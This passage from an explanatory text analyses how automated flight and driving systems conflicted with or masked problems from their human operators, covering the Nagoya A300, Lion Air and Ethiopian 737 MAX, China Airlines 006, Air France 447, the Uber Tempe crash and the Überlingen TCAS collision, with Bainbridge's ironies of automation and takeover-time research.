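Airbus developed a modification that disconnected the autopilot if a pilot pushed on the control column with more than 15 kilograms of force in go-around mode above 400 feet. It offered the change to airlines in a service bulletin on 24 June 1993, ten months before the Nagoya accident, but classified it as "Recommended" rather than "Mandatory". China Airlines decided to modify each flight control computer when it next needed repair, and sent none for repair before the accident. The commission concluded that the modification would have kept the aircraft from getting into this condition.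 It also concluded that Airbus had not explained the earlier incidents well enough for airlines to understand the danger, and that the French authorities should have acted sooner.

*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, 1996) lists 12 factors in the crash, including the crew's poor coordination and late change of control as well as the design. It also records that China Airlines finished the modifications by 7 September 1994, less than five months after the crash.

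### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

The software involved in the 737 MAX crashes was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. Boeing added it to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when the nose was pointing too high, as Creedy (2019) explains in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. When the sensed angle of attack was too large, MCAS trimmed the nose down. It wasn't part of the autopilot and operated while the pilots were flying by hand.

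Lion Air 610 crashed after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, published the official investigation as *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019). According to its summary, MCAS took its data from a single angle-of-attack sensor, which was faulty. Malaysiakini reported that a Florida repair company had miscalibrated the sensor, and that investigators found strong signs that Lion Air's maintenance staff had not tested it when they installed it. The US regulator withdrew the repair company's licence, and the company disputed the regulator's related findings.

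The flight recorder showed the left and right sensors about 21 degrees apart from the take-off run onwards. The effects, listed in KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), began before anyone had reason to think about trim:

- The captain's control column started shaking to warn of a stall as the nose wheel left the runway, and continued for most of the flight.
- A warning about the take-off configuration sounded briefly.
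- Messages indicated that the two pilots' airspeeds disagreed, and then their altitudes.
- The first officer read out further cautions about the automatic brakes and the pressure in the flight controls.
- Synthetic voices later called "bank angle" and "air speed low".

None of these alerts identified MCAS or indicated that the stabiliser was moving. The airspeed message directed the crew to a checklist for unreliable airspeed. The captain first asked for it 57 seconds after the aircraft left the ground. Nearly three minutes later, the first officer said he couldn't find it, and he was still working through the checklist while MCAS was trimming the nose down. The controller knew about a "flight control problem" but continued to give the crew new headings.

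Automatic trimming had begun when the crew retracted the flaps about two minutes into the flight. The trim fell from 6.1 units to 3.8 in about ten seconds (a lower number is further nose-down). The crew extended the flaps again, then retracted them. From 06:25:27 local time, MCAS trimmed the nose down 21 times in just over five minutes. Each time, the captain or another crew member trimmed it back up with the switch on the control column. This interrupted MCAS but did not turn it off, and it usually started again about five seconds after the pilot released the switch.

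At 06:30:48, the captain asked the first officer to take over. KNKT's timeline records the request and the reply, but no explanation of how much the captain had been trimming. The first officer lost control in less than a minute.

The second crash came less than five months later, on 10 March 2019, and killed all 157 people on board Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau attributed the crash to "uncommanded" MCAS inputs caused by faulty angle-of-attack data, according to The Jakarta Post's *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report* (2023). The NTSB agreed that MCAS had repeatedly pitched the nose down. It believed the sensor had lost its vane after hitting an object, most likely a bird, and complained that the Ethiopian report left out the evidence for this.

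### How partly corrected inputs add up

A pilot can appear to be answering every nose-down input and still be losing. If each input takes *m* units of trim and the pilot restores a fraction *r* of it, the loss after *n* rounds is:

loss = *n* × *m* × (1 − *r*)

Towards the end of the Lion Air flight, an eight-second input took about two units. Suppose that the trim starts at 5.4 units and each input takes exactly two:

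- A pilot who restores all of it is back at 5.4 after every round, for as long as he can keep this up.
- A pilot who restores three-quarters loses 0.5 units per round. The trim is down to 3.4 after four rounds and 0.4 after ten.
- A pilot who restores a quarter loses 1.5 units per round, and the trim is at 0.9 after only three.

The time available therefore depends on how much of the automatic movement the pilots reverse in each round. The recorded figures suggest that their switch moved the trim at about 0.2 units per second. Restoring half a unit would take 2.5 seconds, so with the eight-second automatic input and a five-second pause, a round lasts 15.5 seconds, and three rounds take about 47 seconds. Restoring three-quarters of the automatic movement makes each round longer, and ten rounds last almost three and a half minutes.

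The first officer's last recorded inputs resemble the third case.

| Seconds after 06:31:00 | Trim input | Units afterwards | Pull on first officer's column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic, nose down for 8 s | 3.4 (from 5.4) | |
| 8 | First officer, nose up for 1 s | 3.5 | |
| 15 | MCAS for 3 s, then first officer for 1 s | 2.9 | 65 lb |
| 19 | First officer for 4 s | 3.4 | |
| 27 | MCAS for 8 s | 1.3 | 82 lb |
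| 36 | First officer for 2 s | 1.3 | |
| 43 | MCAS for 4 s | 0.3 | 93 lb |

Over this period the automatic system trimmed for 23 seconds and the first officer for eight. He also pulled on the column with increasing force, which moved the elevator but not the stabiliser. The aircraft was soon descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute.

The captain had done better by trimming for longer. The times in KNKT's account add up to about a minute and a half of nose-down trim by MCAS during the 21 inputs, and about two minutes of nose-up trim by the pilots. The pilots needed the extra time because their switch moved the stabiliser more slowly than MCAS did. The captain also often cut an MCAS input short by trimming against it. But he had to repeat this about every 15 seconds, and the aircraft did not show the next pilot how much to trim.

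### Two remedies

In a statement on KNKT's final report, Boeing said it had changed MCAS so that the system turns on only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree, activates only once in response to an erroneous reading, and never trims so far that the pilot can't overcome it with the control column.

The first change would have kept MCAS off throughout Lion Air 610, because the two sensors were 21 degrees apart. MCAS could still activate if both sensors were wrong in the same way, but the second change would limit it to one input. In the formula above, *n* could not exceed one, so inputs could not accumulate. The third change caps the size of that input so that the pilot can overcome it with the elevator, without using the trim switch. Boeing, which made the aircraft, said the changes would prevent the conditions in this accident from "ever happening again".

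The A300 modification leaves the autopilot free to move the stabiliser a long way, but a hard push on the column disconnects the autopilot. If the pilot pushes early, this happens before the stabiliser has moved far. Unlike the MCAS redesign, which limits what MCAS can do before the pilot acts, the modification relies on the pilot to notice and oppose the autopilot.

Each method suits its own system. An autopilot needs to move the stabiliser through a wide range to fly a whole approach, so a tight limit on its authority would make it useless. MCAS had a narrow job, and pilots who had never heard of it couldn't be expected to know when to disconnect it. The commission pointed out that even with the A300 modification, a crew pushing against the autopilot in a go-around below 400 feet could still get into the same condition. Airbus made the modification mandatory in December 1994, following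 a French order.

### Could the crews have recovered?

Pilots already had a remedy for a stabiliser that moved by itself. They could cut the power to the electric trim motor with two switches and then turn the trim wheel by hand. According to the website *Lion Air Flight 610*, which quotes KNKT, Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem immediately and override MCAS, and that this would "not require exceptional piloting skill or strength".

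Some of the evidence supports Boeing. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had faced a similar problem and landed safely, and the captain of Lion Air 610 countered MCAS for five minutes. But neither crew had been told about the system, which was largely unknown before the crash, as Aviation Week reports in *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. KNKT told the victims' families that the causes included design errors and a lack of information on how to handle failures, according to The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019). KNKT also faulted the maintenance and the crew. Its chairman counted nine contributing factors and said that removing any one might have prevented the crash, Antara reported in *Benang kusut penyebab jatuhnya Lion Air JT 610*.

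The Ethiopian crash is more contested because Boeing had sent information about MCAS to every 737 MAX operator four months earlier. The NTSB therefore called the Ethiopian finding about missing documentation misleading. In its formal comments, quoted by Aviation Week, it said that appropriate management of the event, using the available procedures, "would have allowed the crew to recover the airplane". France's investigation bureau, the BEA (2023), accepted the Ethiopian analysis of MCAS's contribution but wanted a better analysis of the crew's performance.

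Both agencies objected that the report included too little about the pilots, but neither denied that MCAS contributed to the crash. Some national interest was also at stake, because Boeing is American and the Ethiopian state owns Ethiopian Airlines. Guzzetti, a former NTSB investigator, said in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* that he had no doubt MCAS "played a major role" and that Boeing deserved the criticism.

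The NTSB may well be right that a crew who followed the procedure could have saved the aircraft. But a design that depends on the procedure works only if almost every crew follows it in time, while a stall warning shakes the column and other alerts suggest different problems. After the Lion Air crash, regulators required airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions but not to provide formal training, according to Aviation Week. One of the three flights described here on which MCAS received false data landed safely. Three flights are far too few to estimate how often crews would recover, but they show that Boeing could not rely on prompt recovery.

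### What the machine could have inferred

The equipment's data already contained some evidence that the pilots were opposing it. At Nagoya, the elevator moved steadily further in the opposite direction to the stabiliser. On Lion Air 610, the pilots reversed MCAS's trim 21 times before the captain handed over control. Near the end of the flight, according to the website *Lion Air Flight 610*, the first officer pulled on the column with 103 pounds of force (about 47 kilograms). That is about three times the force that disconnects the modified A300 autopilot, although forces on two different aircraft are only roughly comparable.

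Wen proposes tracking the distance between the person's commands and the machine's, which would grow as the conflict got worse. In the Nagoya data, the elevator's angle relative to the stabiliser increased from 3.5 degrees to 9.9 while the crew pushed, so even a crude measure would have risen. Wen also proposes formulas for the probability and severity of a conflict, but does not test them against accident data. His suggestion that a third person might settle the conflict would have been little use to the Nagoya crew, whose autopilots were engaged for only 31 seconds.

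A pilot's opposing command is not enough to determine whether the pilot or the automated system is right. A pilot may pull back during a real stall, when the nose needs to come down, and a system that yielded to every pull would remove its protection when the pilot most needed it. A brief push could also be accidental. Both problems are harder when the conflict is over a fact, such as the angle of attack, than when it is over what the crew intend to do.

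The conflict at Nagoya was over whether the crew intended to land or go around. The captain was entitled to continue the landing, and no sensor could detect that he should go around instead. The crew's strong push on the control column, which lasted many seconds, was good evidence that they did not want to climb. The autopilot needed only to disconnect, or at least warn them that it was trimming against them.

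On Lion Air 610, the original version of MCAS read only one angle-of-attack sensor. After each correction by the pilots, it waited a few seconds and trimmed again. The pilots' repeated corrections and the conflicting reading from the second sensor were together a strong reason to stop trimming and tell the crew why, although the corrections alone could not prove that the first sensor's reading was false.

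The Japanese commission also recommended an alert that would sound when the stabiliser moved for too long or approached a dangerous setting, whether or not the autopilot was on. This would have warned the Nagoya crew that the stabiliser was working against them. The Lion Air crew would have had to notice it amid the shaking column and the airspeed and altitude warnings, which had already led the first officer to look for a different checklist.

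## Machines that hide a growing problem and hand back control late

At Nagoya, the first officer could feel the control column getting heavier, but a pilot whose autopilot is coping well with a problem may feel nothing. If an engine on one side loses power and the aircraft begins to roll, the autopilot moves the controls the other way and keeps the aircraft straight and level. If the problem gets worse, the autopilot corrects harder until it reaches its limit. The pilots then have to take over an aircraft that is already leaving its path, having had little reason until then to think about the controls.

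Two quantities describe what is happening. The output is what people watch, such as the aircraft's bank angle. The effort is how much correction the machine applies to keep the output steady. What remains in reserve is:

margin = limit of the correction − effort

A machine's output stays close to its target while any margin remains, so someone who watches only the output can't tell whether that margin is large or nearly gone.

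Some handovers are late or abrupt even though the machine hid no problem beforehand. Either way, the person has to work out what is wrong while already flying or driving.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why people are badly placed to take over from automated systems. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers who consider operators unreliable will automate as much as possible, but leave the operators whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. Usually that means watching for rare failures and taking over when one occurs, which may be the hardest part of the job.

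Operators also lose the practice they need to take over. A skilled plant operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. But operators tend to have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

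Operators also need time to learn what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over from an automatic system within seconds has no time to do this.

People also can't solve the problem simply by paying closer attention. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* did much the same with their own records 12 years after Bainbridge's paper.

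She also pointed out that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting its effects, so that operators see no trend until the process is beyond control. She recommended that automatic systems monitor whatever they control for unusual movements, and that they fail obviously. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she thought that only a reliable automatic response would do, and that if engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant.

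Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies and didn't measure how often takeovers fail. Some of the studies she cited found benefits from automation. In one, people controlled a single variable better by hand, but performance in a more complex cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot. In another, pilots reported planning further ahead during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was flying. Bainbridge argued that designers had given little thought to supporting the work they left to people. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or training them in simulators, and concluded that operators may need the most training for the systems that fail least.

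### China Airlines 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP with 274 people on board was cruising at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles north-west of San Francisco. According to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), as turbulence made the airspeed fluctuate, the system that managed thrust reduced power on all four engines and then increased it. Three engines responded, but the outer engine on the right wing stayed at low power and flamed out about a minute and a half later.

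With more thrust on the left than on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. Pilots counter this mainly with the rudder, which the autopilot could not control. It could only move the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft, and only up to the equivalent of about 22 or 23 degrees of control wheel movement. The flight recorder shows that it reached this limit.

| Local time | Control wheel | Bank angle | Airspeed | Event |
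|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:11:10 | centred | level | 251 knots | Three engines speed up, the fourth does not |
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left | 250 knots | |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left | 243 knots | The fourth engine has flamed out |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left | 3° left | | The autopilot reaches its limit |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° left | level | | The aircraft is rolling slowly to the right |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right | 225 knots | The captain has just released the altitude hold |
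| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right | 221 knots | The captain disconnects the autopilot |

For 2 minutes and 48 seconds after the engine failed to respond, the bank angle stayed within about three degrees of level, and the heading changed by only about four degrees. The captain was watching the falling airspeed and didn't have his hands on the control wheel, which kept turning further to the left. Pilots did not routinely check the wheel's position.

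To regain speed, the captain first tried to lower the nose through the autopilot, then disconnected it to lower the nose faster. Over the next few seconds, the control wheel returned to the centre, which removed the correction that had been resisting a roll to the right. Shortly afterwards, the recorder shows the wheel turned 59 degrees to the right, in the same direction as the roll. The aircraft entered cloud, and the captain and first officer thought their attitude indicators had failed. The NTSB concluded that the instruments were working and that both pilots had lost their sense of which way was up.

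The aircraft rolled through a full turn, pitched down to 68 degrees and lost 10,310 feet in 33 seconds. It came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet, where the captain could see the horizon, and he levelled off at about 9,500. The dive tore away large parts of the horizontal tail. Two people suffered serious injuries, and nobody died.

The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It also found that the autopilot had "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". Under Boeing's training manual, pilots were to trim the rudder after an engine failure and then disengage the autopilot, but the captain did not use the rudder at all before he lost control. The NTSB found that the evidence did not support fatigue as an explanation, although it was after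 two in the morning in Taipei, where the flight had started.

The same engine had lost power on two flights earlier that week, and both had continued safely. The masking made losing control easier but not inevitable. This captain's reliance on automation was not unusual. The NTSB cited two accidents in which DC-10s ran off the end of the runway, at Boston in 1982 and New York in 1984. Both crews had kept using an automatic throttle that was holding a speed well above the one they had selected.

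A warning would have needed no new sensor, since the position of the control wheel already showed how much the autopilot was correcting. The wheel moved from about 7 degrees to 20 between 10:12:40 and 10:13:10. If it moved steadily, it passed half of its limit at about 10:12:50, two minutes before the captain disconnected the autopilot. Even an alert at the limit would have given him 67 seconds. The NTSB thought that he would have noticed the growing force if he had been flying by hand. That is probably right, but he would also have had less attention for the engine. An autopilot with such a warning could have kept flying while he dealt with the engine and trimmed the rudder.

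### Air France 447

Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals probably blocked its pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes used to measure airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, and the autopilot disconnected. It had not been masking a problem for minutes beforehand. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

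The captain had left the cockpit to rest, so two co-pilots were at the controls. The BEA, which investigated the accident, found that these blockages usually clear within a minute or two, and the speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. But the pilot flying had pulled the nose up as soon as he took control. Within about ten seconds it was 11 degrees above the horizon, and the aircraft was climbing at up to 7,000 feet per minute and losing speed. The other co-pilot told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing.

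The aircraft also had less thrust than it needed. The crew had asked for a slightly lower speed shortly before, and the automatic thrust system had reduced engine power to 84 per cent, but level flight required 95. When the system disconnected, the engines stayed at that setting until the crew moved the levers.

Another change, in the plane's control law, was harder to see. A control law is the set of rules an A330's computers follow to translate the pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Under the usual one, normal law, the computers keep the angle of attack below the angle at which the wing stalls, even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. This requires a believable airspeed. When the measured speeds disagree too much, or fall by more than 30 knots in a second, the computers switch to alternate law. The sidestick still raises and lowers the nose in much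 the same way, but the computers now warn the pilot of a stall instead of preventing it.

The switch from normal to alternate law is a mode change by the definition used for the earlier accidents, because pulling the stick fully back is safe in normal law but can cause a stall in alternate law. The aircraft made the change by itself, and the second co-pilot read it out. The BEA thought it possible that the pilot flying did not fully understand the change and still believed that the aircraft could not stall.

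The stall warning became misleading. It relies on angle-of-attack sensors, which need enough air flowing past them. If all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle readings as invalid and keep the warning silent to prevent false alarms. During the accident, the aircraft was so deeply stalled that its measured speeds fell below this threshold, so the warning went silent during the stall.

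| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Aircraft and crew | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The pilot flying takes control and pulls the nose up | Sounds briefly, twice |
| 11 s | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds | Silent |
| 31 s | The left speed display is correct again, at 223 knots | Silent |
| 46 s | The angle of attack is about 6° and rising; the pilot selects full thrust and pulls the nose up | Starts, and continues for 54 s |
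| about 100 s | The captain has just returned; the angle exceeds 40° and the measured speeds become invalid | Stops |
| from about 132 s | The pilot flying pushes the nose down and the speeds become valid | Starts again |
| 263 s | The aircraft hits the sea | |

The warning therefore stopped when the stall was at its worst and came back when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. A pilot could reasonably conclude that lowering the nose was causing the stall. The recordings show when the warning sounded, but they can't show whether the pilot drew this conclusion. The BEA says more cautiously that the interruptions contributed to the captain's confusion after he returned to the cockpit. It believes that by then only a very determined crew who understood the situation might have recovered.

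Bainbridge's point about practice applies here too. The BEA observed that airline pilots are unlikely to meet an approach to a stall more than a few times in their careers, and that the safety of the system rests on the assumption that they will still recognise one and respond within a few seconds. The pilot flying had 2,936 hours of flight experience. He had practised responding to a stall warning in a simulator during his A320 training, and had practised responding to unreliable airspeed that February. At the A330's cruising speed, the angle of attack was only about 1.5 degrees below the level that triggers the stall warning.

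### Would more alerts have helped?

More warnings are an obvious remedy for both flights, and on China Airlines 006 one more would probably have helped. The cockpit was fairly quiet, and nobody knew that the autopilot was running out of roll control. An alert would have told the crew a minute or more before they lost control.

The crew of Air France 447 received many alerts. An alarm sounded when the autopilot disconnected, and a series of messages followed. An altitude alert then sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. The stall warning was a synthetic voice repeating "stall", followed by a sound like a cricket. Neither co-pilot mentioned it, and the BEA could not rule out that they had failed to identify it in the noise. The messages on the central display gave no procedure for the loss of airspeed.

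The flight director contradicted the stall warning. It is a pair of crossbars on the pilot's display that show how to move the aircraft to follow the selected path. The bars disappeared when the speeds became invalid, then reappeared automatically in a different mode, with a target climb rate of 1,400 feet per minute. While the stall warning indicated that the angle of attack was too high, the bars indicated that the pilot should raise the nose slightly. The BEA thought he had probably been trying to follow them. He said he had the impression they "have speed" and reduced the thrust, so he may also have believed that the aircraft was flying too fast.

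An extra alarm would have competed with all this for the crew's attention. Changes to the existing equipment look more promising, such as keeping the flight director off until the crew choose to restore it. Pilots were already supposed to switch it off under the procedure for unreliable airspeed, but this crew never started that procedure. The aircraft also did not display the angle of attack, which the stall warning depended on. A single message that the airspeed was unreliable, with the first steps of the procedure, might have helped the crew more than several messages about the consequences. It is impossible to say whether such a message would have saved this flight, because the pilot pulled the nose up within seconds.

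### The Uber test car in Tempe

The supervisor of an automated car has much less time to react than a pilot at 35,000 feet. Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to intervene if the system failed. The official investigation is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

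The system saw Herzberg in plenty of time but could not settle on what she was:

- **5.6 seconds before impact:** The system detected her. It did not classify her as a pedestrian, because it made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, Smart Cities Dive reports.
- **The next four seconds:** Its classification kept changing, for example between "vehicle" and "other". Each change reset the tracking, according to *Blind Spot*, so the system discarded the earlier positions that would have shown her moving towards the car's path.
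- **1.5 seconds:** She was partly in the car's lane. The system took her for a stationary object and planned to steer around her.
- **1.2 seconds:** It now classified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and abandoned the plan. The car was travelling at 40 miles per hour.
- **0.2 seconds:** It alerted the operator that it was starting to slow down. She grabbed the wheel, which disengaged the system.

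The gap between the last two events was deliberate. Uber's software suppressed hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, so that it could check that the hazard was real or the operator could take over. The system produced false alarms, and needless emergency stops are dangerous too. But the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. If braking could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the software only sounded the alert and slowed the car gradually. The Volvo's own emergency braking might have activated, but it was switched off whenever Uber's computer was driving.

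A rough calculation shows how the delay affected the impact speed. At 40 miles per hour a car covers 17.9 metres per second, so the car was about 21 metres from Herzberg when the system recognised the emergency. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by about 7 metres per second every second, so stopping from that speed takes about 23 metres. If the brakes had reached full force immediately, the car would have hit her at about 10 miles per hour. After the one-second delay, the car had less than four metres left, and full braking would have slowed it only to about 37 miles per hour. Real brakes take a moment to build up force, so 10 miles per hour is a best case.

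Fortune (2019) reports that the operator was watching a video on a mobile device. The road was dry and had street lighting, so she would probably have seen Herzberg in time if she had been looking ahead. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. She had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, less than the half hour in the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cites, so this is not a clear case of attention failing after sustained monitoring.

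But she could not have known from the car that anything was wrong. It held its course as it would have on an empty road, and gave no sign that the software had been repeatedly reclassifying an object ahead for several seconds, or that it was holding back the brakes while it waited for her to take over. A supervisor needs to pay much closer attention when a system can't identify what it has found than when it has found nothing, but this system looked the same in both cases.

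Uber had also weakened supervision. Less than five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, while companies such as Cruise still used two. Its test unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Uber later told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. This is the company's own estimate, but it suggests that the sensors had collected enough information and the software had used it badly.

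### How long drivers take to resume control

Researchers usually study this in driving simulators. The participant sits in a car that drives itself, often while reading or doing another task, until the car signals them to take over. Takeover time is the time from that signal until the participant steers, brakes or switches the automation off.

Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 drivers at 70 miles per hour for *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, published in 2017. There was no emergency, and the drivers could take over when they felt ready. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for drivers who had been reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 seconds to almost 26.

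In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take back control. They responded sooner in urgent situations and later if they were holding a device such as a phone. These averages depend heavily on the situations that researchers choose to test. Participants in a simulator also usually know that a request is coming, so someone on a familiar commute whose car hasn't needed help for months may well be slower.

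A driver can also respond quickly without understanding what is happening. When Christian Gold and colleagues compared warnings of five and seven seconds in 2013, drivers with the shorter warning acted sooner but generally handled the situation worse. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to steer stably again after the automation switched off. The Tempe operator's takeover time would count as excellent, since she had her hands on the wheel within a fraction of a second of the alert.

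The same distinction applies in a cockpit. The pilot of Air France 447 said he had the controls almost as soon as the autopilot disconnected. The captain of China Airlines 006 disconnected his autopilot himself, but by then the aircraft was banked at 64 degrees and he didn't realise how far it had rolled.

### How much warning a person needs

A warning is early enough if the person has time to notice it, work out what is happening and act, and if the action then has time to take effect:

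warning time needed = detection + orientation + action

For a driver who has to stop for something in the road, the action term is the time the car would take to cover its braking distance at its original speed. A car at speed *v* that slows at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, so this time is *v*/2*a*. At 40 miles per hour, with the braking rate used above, it is 1.3 seconds. The table adds this to the takeover times from the experiments, on the generous assumption that drivers have understood the situation by the time they respond.

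| Driver's response | Takeover time | Warning needed before impact | Distance at 40 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average across 129 studies | 2.7 s | 4.0 s | 71 m |
| Median while reading, no emergency | 6.1 s | 7.4 s | 132 m |
| Slowest of the 26 drivers, no emergency | 25.7 s | 27.0 s | 482 m |

The alert to the operator in Tempe came 0.2 seconds before impact. If it had come at 5.6 seconds, when the car first detected Herzberg, a driver with the average response time could have stopped, but one who took as long as the typical reader could not. These figures are not strict minimums, because a driver can sometimes avoid a collision by steering or by slowing enough for the other person to get clear. But a company that plans for the average response time doesn't allow enough time for slower drivers.

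An operator who was alerted to every unidentified object at the roadside would soon learn to ignore the alerts. A car that can't reliably warn her several seconds ahead therefore has to brake by itself. Bainbridge argued that any failure that develops within seconds needs an automatic response like this. The operator can still help with slower problems, for example by taking over before a stretch of road that the system handles badly.

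Aircraft at cruising height usually leave more time, and there the formula helps to show which part went wrong. On China Airlines 006, it was detection. The captain had more than three minutes in which he could easily have trimmed the rudder, but he didn't know that he needed to help the autopilot. On Air France 447, the crew detected the failure immediately and had 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began, but they never worked out what was happening. An earlier alarm would not have shortened that step, because the pilots had to find out for themselves which instruments they could still trust.

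## Two sources of instruction that do not know of each other

The pilots of Air France 447 had a stall warning and a flight director that contradicted each other. Over Überlingen in southern Germany in 2002, a controller on the ground and a computer in the cockpit gave conflicting instructions for keeping two aircraft apart. Either plan would probably have worked on its own, but neither took account of the other.

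### How TCAS chooses its advice

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, in case air traffic control fails to keep them apart. It works independently of controllers and their equipment. The FAA's booklet on the system describes the steps:

1. About once a second, TCAS sends out a radio signal. Nearby aircraft answer it automatically through their transponders, the same units that answer air traffic control radar, and normally include their altitude.
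2. TCAS works out the other aircraft's distance from the delay before the reply, and its direction from the antenna. Successive replies show how fast the distance is shrinking.
3. It estimates the time left until the two aircraft are closest, and whether they will be at nearly the same height by then.
4. If they will be, it gives a traffic advisory ("traffic, traffic"), which prepares the crew and helps them look for the other aircraft. If the danger persists, it gives a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb".

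The estimate in step 3 is a simple division:

time to closest approach (seconds) = 3,600 × distance (nautical miles) ÷ closing speed (knots)

Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, TCAS issues a traffic advisory 48 seconds before the estimated closest approach and a resolution advisory at 35 seconds. Using time instead of distance gives crews about the same warning whether the other aircraft is approaching quickly or slowly. When two aircraft converge very slowly, the estimated time can stay long even when they are dangerously close, so TCAS also uses minimum distances.

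According to the TCAS data, the two aircraft at Überlingen were flying at 516 and 499 knots on paths almost at right angles. Their closing speed was therefore √(516² + 499²), or about 718 knots. At that speed, aircraft close 9.6 nautical miles in 48 seconds and 7.0 in 35 seconds. The recorded advisories came at 9.94 and 7.11 nautical miles, close to the calculated distances.

TCAS chooses between a climb and a descent by projecting both forward and comparing the vertical gap each would produce. It assumes that the pilot responds within five seconds and then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute. At that rate, an aircraft covers about 750 feet in the remaining 30 seconds, so if one aircraft climbs and the other descends, they end up roughly 1,500 feet apart.

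The advice to the two aircraft has to be complementary, so when one aircraft's TCAS selects a climb, it sends a message that restricts the other's TCAS to downward advice. If both select the same direction at once, the TCAS on the aircraft with the higher transponder address switches. A crew that does the opposite of its advice is therefore likely to be moving the same way as the other aircraft.

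### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels and a Tupolev Tu-154M carrying passengers from Moscow to Barcelona were both flying at 36,000 feet under Zurich air traffic control. The official report is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU.

| Time (UTC) | Controller | Boeing 757 | Tupolev |
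|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 ft | | The captain orders a descent before the controller finishes |
| 21:34:56 | Finishes speaking | TCAS: "descend, descend" | TCAS: "climb, climb", as the pilot flying pushes the nose down |
| 21:35:03 | Repeats the instruction | Descending | Acknowledges and keeps descending |
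| 21:35:10 | | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
| 21:35:19 | Does not hear the 757's report | Reports "TCAS descent" | |
| 21:35:24 | | | TCAS: "increase climb" |
| 21:35:32 | | Collision at 34,890 ft | Collision at 34,890 ft |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died, 69 of them on the Tupolev.

The controller told the Tupolev to descend because its control strip, which gave him its flight data, showed it at 35,000 feet after the Trasadingen radio beacon anyway. TCAS selected a climb for the Tupolev because it was about 50 feet higher than the 757. BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, although late, would still have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The TCAS advice would also have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed it.

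The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. A co-pilot sitting behind the others, with no official role on the flight, said, "It says climb." The captain replied, "He is guiding us down." The co-pilot asked, "Descend?", but the controller's second call interrupted them. That call made the descent seem more clearly right, especially because the controller added that the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet. The 757 had already left that height. The controller also said it was ahead to the right, but it was to the left.

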